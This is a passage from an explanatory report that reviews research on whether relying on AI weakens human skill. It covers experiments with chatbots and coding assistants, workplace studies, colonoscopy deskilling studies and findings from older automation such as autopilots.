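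However, people who were paid and received feedback also solved more problems without AI. On the one question everyone answered alone, 64 percent of them were correct, compared with 42 percent of the others. When the chatbot was wrong, 46 percent of the first group and 31 percent of the second were correct. Its wrong answers therefore still lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the first group and about 12 in the second. The first group resisted more of the chatbot's mistakes, but its accuracy could also fall further because more of its members could answer correctly alone.

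Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so their experiment doesn't establish which of the two mattered. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback separately. Their participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In some conditions, the adviser was an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer, and in others it always argued for the wrong one.

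When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded people 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent. People apparently could not tell from the conversations alone that one assistant was always wrong. They tended to trust the AI from the start and became more sceptical only after seeing its mistakes.

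Together with the modest effect of money on the film questions, this suggests that feedback matters more than pay, though the tasks were very different. Many workers do not get such feedback. A consultant may never find out whether a market forecast was based on a false figure, and an engineer may discover a fault months after accepting the code.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used an AI system with planted misinformation to answer a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The participants who relied on it least made sure they understood the task and looked closely at the details. The most reliant participants often skipped that step, copied whole paragraphs, and accepted false information even when they had hesitated over it. These habits could cause over-reliance or just reflect low interest in the task.

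### What office workers report

Experiments with planted errors test how people use an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work by surveying 319 people who used AI in their jobs at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks, from writing marketing copy to looking up laws. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and whether six kinds of mental work had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI.

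Participants reported critical thinking in 59 percent of the examples. The share of examples in which they reported less effort with AI ranged from 55 percent for evaluating work to 79 percent for understanding and organizing information. People who were more confident that AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while people who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to.

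Confidence was modestly linked to effort. On a five-point scale, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with 0.23 points less effort in evaluating the result, so someone extremely confident in it would rate that effort about 0.9 points lower than someone not at all confident. Each extra point of confidence in oneself was associated with 0.10 points more effort.

Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation. One alternative explanation is that people trust AI most on simple tasks where little can go wrong. A participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said critical thinking had not felt relevant. If he was right about the task, it made sense for him to think less about it.

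It is also unclear what people mean when they report less effort. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought just as much but found it easier with support, handed the thinking over to the AI, thought less overall, or confused the effort of critical thinking with effort in general. Only some of these would be a reason for concern, and the same questionnaire answer could reflect any of them.

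Like Gerlich's questionnaire, the survey relied on self-ratings, and the raised confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments is another reason to doubt such ratings. Examining the finished work would not be conclusive either, since a person who leaves a draft unchanged may have read it closely and found nothing to fix. People can also fail to think critically without over-relying on AI in the strict sense. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who settles for a correct but mediocre answer.

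Self-reports are more useful for finding out how people spend their time and why. The participants described a shift from doing tasks to supervising them. They spent less time finding information and solving problems, and more time verifying information and adapting the AI's solutions to their needs. A lawyer said that ChatGPT tended to make up information that supported his argument, so he spent time checking it. A programmer found that adapting generated code to his existing code took more effort than writing the code himself.

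Some people had good reasons for not checking the AI's answers. Forty-four participants said they lacked time, including a salesperson who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Another 11 thought checking was not part of their job, such as one who wrote marketing campaigns that another team would verify. A further 58 described obstacles to checking, such as not knowing enough about the subject.

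### Learning to program with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire such knowledge while an AI system helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that handle several operations at once.

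According to a summary by Anthropic, which published the research, the engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant in a sidebar that had access to their code and could produce the complete solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The researchers had told them about the quiz beforehand, but had also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

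The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent (*d* = 0.74). Engineer's Codex gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With 26 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for the effect runs from about *d* = 0.2 to 1.3, so the true loss could be small or very large.

The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic expects AI to save more time on repetitive or familiar tasks, and its earlier analysis found that AI could cut the time for some tasks by 80 percent.

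The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, and the researchers suspect that this taught them how to debug. If so, the assistant hindered learning partly because it worked well enough to spare people those errors. Nobody had known Trio beforehand, so the quiz measured a failure to acquire a skill and could not show deskilling.

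The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
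| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom half of the table averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the top half averaged about 33 percent. Not everyone who asked for complete code scored low. The two people with the highest average asked for it and then questioned the assistant about the code.

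As in the fraction experiments, people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the two main groups. The researchers also called a pattern high-scoring if its average was at least 65 percent, so the sharp division between high-scoring patterns and the rest is partly a result of that cutoff. No pattern included more than seven people.

The trial cannot prove that AI makes its users slower or dumber. The AI group was not slower, and the quiz took place minutes after the task, so we do not know whether the difference lasted. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke was sceptical of how people received the trial, saying they treated it as proof of both claims. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a paper on non-experts who build software with AI, cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which access to a code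 generator did not damage learning.

### Consultants who lost the tool

People who learn less with AI may still use it to do work they otherwise couldn't. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes an experiment on this at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. In early 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants to two groups. One group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and training in using it for technical problems. The other was trained to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

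Each consultant attempted two of three data science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The tasks were writing code to clean two datasets, answering questions about statistics, and predicting the results of football matches. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be helpful but would get the answer wrong on its own.

The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. In coding, they came within 14 points of the average for the firm's own data scientists, who worked without AI, while the other consultants were 63 points behind. More than 60 percent of the participants had never written code or knew only the basics.

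Both groups then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the others. The researchers compare AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes a person stronger only while they wear it. In Fan's terms, *Y* was much higher with ChatGPT, but there was no sign that Δ*K* was higher too.

That is different from a loss of skill, since the consultants with ChatGPT did no worse than people who had spent the same time searching the web. Nobody had answered the five questions before the tasks, so both groups may have learned a little or neither may have learned anything. Five questions are also too few to detect a small difference. Only 487 of the 986 consultants completed both tasks, although the dropout rate was similar in the two groups.

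Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at judging what it could do. Afterwards, the researchers asked both groups how likely it was to solve seven problems. ChatGPT could not solve four of them, such as choosing the best move in noughts and crosses. For each of these four, consultants who had used ChatGPT rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. Using a tool on tasks where it helps may therefore make people more likely to over-rely on it for other tasks.

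### Support staff who kept their gains

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found more lasting benefits at a company that gave its support staff an AI system that suggested replies during text chats with customers. After two months, new employees who had the system from the start were solving about 2.5 problems an hour. Those without it took eight to ten months to reach the same speed.

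The system occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers see how people worked without it. Staff who had used it for only a month handled chats during a failure about as slowly as they had before they received it. After three months of use, staff were faster during failures than they had been before they received the system. They seemed to have learned something from its suggestions.

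This evidence comes from real work, but it is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. Failures were rare and did not affect everyone, so the chats that took place during them may have been unusual. The estimated time savings were 15 to 25 percent during failures, compared with 10 to 15 percent when the system was working. Losing the suggestions is unlikely to have made people faster, so the kinds of chats probably differed. For chats during failures, the researchers could also measure only how long they lasted, not whether the customer's problem was solved.

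Support workers who had followed the most suggestions improved most when the system was down, while those who had often ignored them did not improve. But among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, those who relied most on AI did worst on the quiz. The results probably differ because an engineer could paste in a page of code without reading it, whereas a support worker got practice by considering a short message, sending it to a customer and seeing how the customer responded.

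Support staff also had much more opportunity to practise without AI. They followed only 38 percent of the system's suggestions on average, and it offered none in 30 to 40 percent of chats even when it was working, so they still wrote many replies themselves. They met similar problems every day for months, while the engineers and consultants spent a few hours at most on unfamiliar tasks.

| Study | What the AI supplied | Opportunity to practise | Result without AI |
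|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Any amount of code, on request | One task of up to 35 minutes | Lower quiz score |
| Wiles and colleagues | Code and advice that needed correction | Two tasks of up to 90 minutes | No difference on five questions |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Short replies to some messages | Months of similar chats | Faster chats after about three months |

The tests also differed. Support workers had to keep doing the same job when a system failed, whereas the consultants had to answer general questions about topics such as probability. People can get better at a job without being able to explain the principles behind it. The consultants might have shown some improvement if the researchers had asked them to clean another dataset by hand.

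### When agents do whole tasks

In much software work by late 2026, engineers describe a whole task to a coding agent instead of asking for code one piece at a time. The agent is an AI system that edits files, runs the program and tries again when something fails. The engineer may see only the finished change. This most resembles how four people in Shen and Tamkin's trial worked when they had the assistant write everything, but it involves the engineer even less.

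Agents also correct many of their own mistakes before anyone sees them. If the group without AI learned to debug by fixing errors, engineers who delegate whole tasks will get less of that practice than people who use a chat assistant. This is an inference from a small trial with an older kind of tool. It applies most clearly to engineers who are learning something new, since those who already know a system have less left to learn.

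First-hand accounts suggest that over-reliance is hard to notice in oneself. In *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani distinguishes delegating work while still taking responsibility for the answer from feeling that nothing is left to check. He writes that the line between the two shifts from day to day, and that "most of us are crossing it without noticing". This is one engineer's impression of his profession, but if he is right, surveys like the one by Lee and colleagues will underestimate the problem, because people can't report what they haven't noticed.

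Checking an agent's work is also harder than checking a single answer. *Repair as Representational Work* contrasts spreadsheet analysis, where users can judge the result directly, with software spread over many files, which they can judge only by reading the code or running it. It describes an earlier study of 24 programmers, who had difficulty understanding, debugging and repairing code suggested by GitHub Copilot, even though the suggestions were much smaller than what an agent produces.

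Software has an advantage over most office work because engineers can write automatic tests that show within seconds whether a program behaves as intended. This kind of feedback made people more selective in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But a test catches only the errors its author thought of, and when the agent writes both the program and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

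A more reliable agent may make over-reliance more likely. Suppose an agent completes 50 tasks and makes a serious mistake in one. An engineer who approves every change unread will get the same result on the other 49 as one who reads each change carefully, and in much less time. Jones and colleagues found that people lost trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes, and here they would rarely see any. Researchers could measure over-reliance in such work by planting faults in agents' code and counting how many get through review.

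*Cognitive Tours* (2026) proposes treating understanding as a "deliverable" that developers are expected to produce along with the code. This would take up some of the time that the AI agent saves.

Delegation could also affect who gets to learn. Junior engineers have traditionally started with simple tasks, which were useful to the employer and taught them the trade. If an agent does those tasks more cheaply, training a beginner becomes a pure expense, and another firm may get the benefit if the beginner leaves. Fan cites research, based on American data, that describes generative AI as "seniority-biased" technological change, meaning that it favours experienced workers over beginners.

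A fall in junior hiring would not by itself show that AI weakens anyone's skills. Firms also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or when they overhired in earlier years, and those they do hire may learn as well as before. If AI were the cause, the profession would have fewer experienced engineers ten years later, even if every working engineer kept their skills. That loss would not appear in any of the experiments described here, because they test only people who already have a job or a place in the study.

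In the customer-support study, by contrast, the AI system made new employees productive within two months, which gives an employer more reason to hire them. The effect on beginners may therefore depend on whether AI helps them do their work or does it in their place.

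## Whether experienced doctors lose skill after using AI

Most of the evidence on whether AI weakens experienced doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy. It is a better test of deskilling than the workplace experiments, where the engineers and consultants were mostly doing unfamiliar tasks and so had little skill to lose. Many doctors have performed colonoscopies for years, and there is an established measure of how well they do them.

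### What the adenoma detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon and inspects the lining while withdrawing it. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them during the same procedure. Some are small, flat or hidden behind a fold. Doctors miss about 26 percent of adenomas in a single colonoscopy, according to research cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025).

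The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* describes it as the most important and best validated measure of quality, because it depends on both how thoroughly a doctor inspects the colon and how well they recognize what they see.

A drop of a few percentage points in a doctor's adenoma detection rate can matter to patients. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* cites a large Californian study from 2014 in which each additional point was associated with 3 percent fewer cancers after colonoscopy and 5 percent fewer deaths from them. If the same relationship holds when detection falls, a six-point drop would be associated with about 20 percent more of these cancers, since 1/0.97⁶ is about 1.2. But this is only an association, and doctors who find more adenomas may also be more careful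 in other ways. Healio (2025) reports a Polish study in which patients had less cancer when their doctor's detection rate rose from below 26 percent, but a rise from a higher starting rate made no difference.

AI detection systems analyse the live picture and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining. In 20 randomized trials, they raised the detection rate by an average of about eight percentage points. The doctor still has to steer the camera, clean and expose the lining, and decide whether the box contains anything worth removing.

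### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a wider trial, the centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the system was introduced with those from about three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, so the doctors could get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

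Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers also compared the odds of finding an adenoma, which are the number of patients in whom doctors found one divided by the number in whom they did not. The odds were 0.40 before AI and 0.29 after. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and which doctor did the procedure, the researchers found that the later odds were 0.69 times the earlier ones (interval 0.53 to 0.89). Applying this odds ratio to the earlier rate gives about 215 patients per thousand with an adenoma found, slightly fewer than the 224 observed.

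Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before they began using AI and 0.063 after, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a real change, but they don't suggest that the doctors began to miss large or obvious lesions.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The study took place within a randomized trial, but its main result was not randomized. The trial assigned days to AI or no AI only after the system arrived. Nobody randomly assigned patients or doctors to the period before it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

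One result suggests that something else did change. On days when the AI system was on, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3 percent, lower than their unaided rate before the system was introduced. If AI had added the usual eight percentage points to their earlier rate, they would have reached about 36 percent. Detection would fall both with and without AI if patients had fewer adenomas or doctors had less time.

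Deskilling could produce the same pattern if doctors had become less thorough in general, because the system cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that randomized trials may overstate AI's benefit because the doctors in them do worse than usual on days without it. In their own data, however, results on days with and without AI differed by only three points, which could easily be due to chance.

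The recorded differences between the earlier and later patients explain little of the drop in adenoma detection. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, and had a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to account for the whole drop. A three-year fall in the median age implies a much smaller shift. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. For example, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35 percent of the earlier patients and 40 percent of the later ones.

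Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier and more tired.

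But the increase in workload may be smaller than it looks. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 of the earlier procedures. Four independent clinics would be unlikely to have such similar totals if the researchers had counted every eligible patient, so the earlier total may be incomplete. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the paper does not explain in detail how patients were selected. She also notes that it does not report withdrawal times (how long doctors spent inspecting the colon), which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

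The fall was also very uneven. Detection dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at the centre with the highest initial rate, but barely changed at the centre with the lowest, going from 21.7 to 20.9 percent. The researchers mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, though chance could explain the men's decline. With so few doctors, the difference may reflect where the five women worked more than their sex. If the women's rate had held steady, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six.

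### The published letters

Three letters about the study appeared in the same journal in December 2025. None settles whether the fall was real, but they disagree about what it would mean. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the fall "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the original paper. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the lining or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

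Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried that doctors with AI may start looking for the system's markings instead of for polyps. They also point out that the Polish study's detection rate left out serrated lesions, which are flatter growths that can also lead to cancer.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be larger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also agree with Kyle Lam, who wrote the third letter, that effects on less experienced doctors need study. They compare their result with the decline of manual flying skills among airline pilots, but describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is "genuine". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also treats such single before-and-after studies as a reason for further research, not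 as proof.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

If a few months of AI use could lower experienced doctors' detection rate by a fifth, several years of use should have a clear effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. There were 53 of them, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Half of the examination rooms had an AI system, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room on age, sex, reason for the colonoscopy and how clean the bowel was, which left 2,356 in each group.

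*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study, gives detection rates of 40.5 percent with AI and 32.4 percent without it. Each rate combines all three years, so it cannot show whether performance declined over that time. To check for a decline, the researchers kept a running score of the unaided procedures and compared it, after every 50, with limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance.

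Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before AI was introduced got better at finding them without AI over the three years. Those who started below 25 percent showed no clear change, and their scores stayed between the two limits.

Every doctor in the study used AI, so we do not know how they would have developed without it. They might have improved even more over the three years, or practice might have hidden a small loss of skill from using AI. The study excluded beginners. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the results, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial is less reliable on the Polish study. It describes the fall there as greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

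Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the system may distract doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones. If so, a doctor could keep a high adenoma detection rate and still protect patients less well.

*Reply to Henry and East*, from the research team, reports cancers in 1.8 percent of patients without AI and 0.7 percent of patients with it. It also gives the counts as 31 and 16, but 31 of the 2,356 patients without AI is only 1.3 percent. For high-grade adenomas, which have the most abnormal cells, it reports 4.6 and 3.0 percent, but its counts of 79 and 72 give 3.4 and 3.1 percent. If the counts are right and nobody was left out, the two groups hardly differed in high-grade adenomas. Cancers would still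 be about twice as common in the group without AI, a difference that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would seldom have missed them with or without AI. The team therefore thinks the rooms without AI probably received sicker patients, despite the matching. This is a reasonable answer to Henry and East, but it also weakens the evidence against deskilling, because a change over the years in which patients went to those rooms could hide a decline in the doctors' skill.

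### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison planned in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers analysed 5,013 procedures and counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp that looked five millimetres or larger. This measure, which they used instead of counting adenomas, needs no laboratory analysis.

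| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but once the analysis took account of which doctor did each procedure, their detection rate in the last phase was practically the same as in the first (odds ratio 1.03). The unadjusted figures suggest that they kept over half of the gain because the doctors with better detection rates count for more in the last phase. The three of the seven doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14 to 25 procedures each in that phase.

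For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), which corresponds to anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two. A smaller lasting loss than the Polish one is therefore quite possible, but one as large fits these data poorly, although the two studies counted different things.

The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Some doctors in the study disliked the system's sound signal, and the researchers suggest that experienced ones may have been reluctant to rely on it. If they largely ignored the system, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have made up for some harm from AI.

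Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might last only as long as a doctor keeps switching between working with and without AI. But the Japanese doctors also switched for three years, and their unaided detection held up. Either switching was more harmful at the Polish centres for some reason, or AI was not the main cause of the fall in detection there.

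### Trainees who learned with AI

Orzeszko and colleagues studied six doctors who had just finished their training, which involved at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Three had trained with AI detection and three without it. The researchers examined each doctor's first 1,000 procedures without AI, 6,000 in all.

Doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for those trained without it. They found serrated lesions in 12.5 percent of patients, compared with 7.1 percent. They also seemed to take about a minute longer to inspect the colon, but 38 percent of these times were missing. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to look carefully. A trainee who has to check whether a marked spot is really a polyp gets practice with immediate feedback, as the customer-support staff did when they considered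 each suggested reply.

The reported interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is too narrow because it is based on the 6,000 patients and doesn't account for there being only six doctors. In earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. If doctors' true rates had a standard deviation of five points, the difference between the averages of two random groups of three would have a standard deviation of about four points. A five-point gap would then not be unusual even if the training made no difference. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to the two groups, and their mentors may have differed.

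| Study | Doctors | How researchers measured the effect on unaided work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | Before AI arrived and while doctors used it on other days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no beginners | Trend over three years of using AI in some rooms | Held steady or improved |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | Before AI and after its removal | No clear change in either group |
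| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | Doctors trained with AI and doctors trained without it | 35.5% with AI training, 30.3% without |

Only one of the four studies found a loss of skill, and in that study patients and workload changed at the same time as the technology. The other three are too small or too loosely controlled to show that AI is harmless. A better experiment would randomly assign doctors, not patients or days, to work with or without AI for a year, and then compare the two groups' unaided work.

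### How doctors might lose skill

If AI did contribute to the fall in adenoma detection in the Polish study, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors averaged about 42 unaided procedures each in the earlier period and 34 in the later one, plus about 39 with AI. With decades of experience, they would hardly have forgotten what an adenoma looks like after doing about eight fewer unaided procedures. Osmani similarly asked whether doctors had lost a skill in three months or had only changed their habits.

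Visual search is one habit that might change. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited by both Budzyń and colleagues and their critics, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when an AI system was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks may keep searching less without them. But the experiment measured eye movements only while doctors had AI, so it does not show that the habit carries over to work without it.

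Doctors might also become less vigilant. Budzyń and colleagues describe a study of mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. That could happen without any change in skill, since people who expect a second check have less reason to concentrate. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors may feel less responsible for decisions they are used to sharing with a machine.

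Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing doctors in different ways after some months of AI use:

- Show them still images and ask which contain an adenoma. If they do worse than before, they have lost the ability to recognize adenomas, which is deskilling in the full sense.
- Track their eyes during unaided procedures. If they recognize adenomas in still images but look at less of the screen, the problem is how they search.
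- Follow their detection rate over several weeks without AI. Lapsed vigilance should recover quickly, with no retraining.
- Tell them that a colleague will review a recording of the procedure. If detection rises at once, they had the skill all along and were not applying it fully.

What hospitals need to do depends on whether doctors have lost skill or are only paying less attention. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen may need only a reminder or an audit, while one who no longer recognizes a flat adenoma needs teaching. The distinction also matters for the drug comparison, because its third premise requires skill to decline through lack of practice. Paying less attention on days without AI would harm patients just as much, but it would not by itself make the next use of AI more valuable the way the translator's fading skill did.

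### Doctors who may never acquire the skill

An experienced doctor who relies on AI has existing skills to fall back on. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 paper that draws lessons from aviation, argues that for younger clinicians, deskilling is less of a worry than never acquiring the skills ("never-skilling") or learning the wrong thing from the system's errors. On this view, clinicians who train with AI from the start could become competent at operating the system but not at understanding patients.

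*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* applies the concern about lost practice to diagnosis. Doctors learn to diagnose by repeatedly working out what explains a patient's symptoms, test results and history, then finding out whether they were right. An AI system that supplies the explanation takes away that practice.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a resident, a doctor in specialist training, planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. Traditionally, the resident interprets the images and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If an AI system classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, the resident may become good at checking answers without learning to produce them. Unlike a surgeon with years of experience, the resident may have no independent judgement to compare with the system's recommendation.

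Few medical studies have tested this argument directly. The trainees studied by Orzeszko and colleagues are a limited counterexample, because their AI system helped with only one part of the job. It marked suspicious spots, but the trainees still had to steer the camera and judge every spot themselves, under supervision, at least 500 times. A system that writes out a diagnosis with reasons leaves a trainee much less to do. It is closer to the assistant that Shen and Tamkin gave their engineers, who learned less about the new library than engineers who worked without the assistant.

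Results from simulators are mixed. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a 2026 review of randomized trials, found that AI coaching taught surgical and other invasive procedures better than traditional teaching did. But it describes a study by Fazlollahi and colleagues in which learners showed only limited improvement on real tasks once the AI feedback was turned off. The review suggests that learners may have come to depend on the prompts.

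Hospitals could also find never-skilling hard to notice, because a supervisor who sees a sound treatment plan cannot easily tell whether the trainee worked it out or approved the AI's suggestion. *Deskilling dilemma* adds that trainees often understand the technology better than the senior doctors who are supposed to supervise its use.

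## What decades of older automation did to human skill

The colonoscopy studies lasted three years at most, and no study of generative AI can last much longer yet, because people have used it widely for only about four years. Autopilots, accounting software, satellite navigation and pocket calculators have been taking over mental work for longer, and researchers have tested what some of their users can still do without them. But few researchers followed the same people for long, so this evidence rarely shows a skill changing over decades.

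### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then keep a person on hand to take over when the machine fails. But someone who only watches a machine gets no practice at doing its job, and tends to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal.

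A more reliable machine makes this worse, since its operator steps in less often. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand. The next generation may never acquire the skills that these operators risk losing.

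### Airline pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which calculates the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted serious errors.

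The pilots could still fly by hand. In one test they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls. During the arrival phase, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes and 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 1 and 4 with full automation. Chance could explain these differences, even though only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying this way.

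The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate with radio beacons and charts instead of the flight management computer. All of them had trained with beacons early in their careers, but none still practised with them.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a serious error |
|---|---|
| Tune in to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
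| Stay above the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a serious error. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment. They went wrong mainly because they did not check the chart, work out where they were or decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of all this mentally is "flat-out intellectual work".

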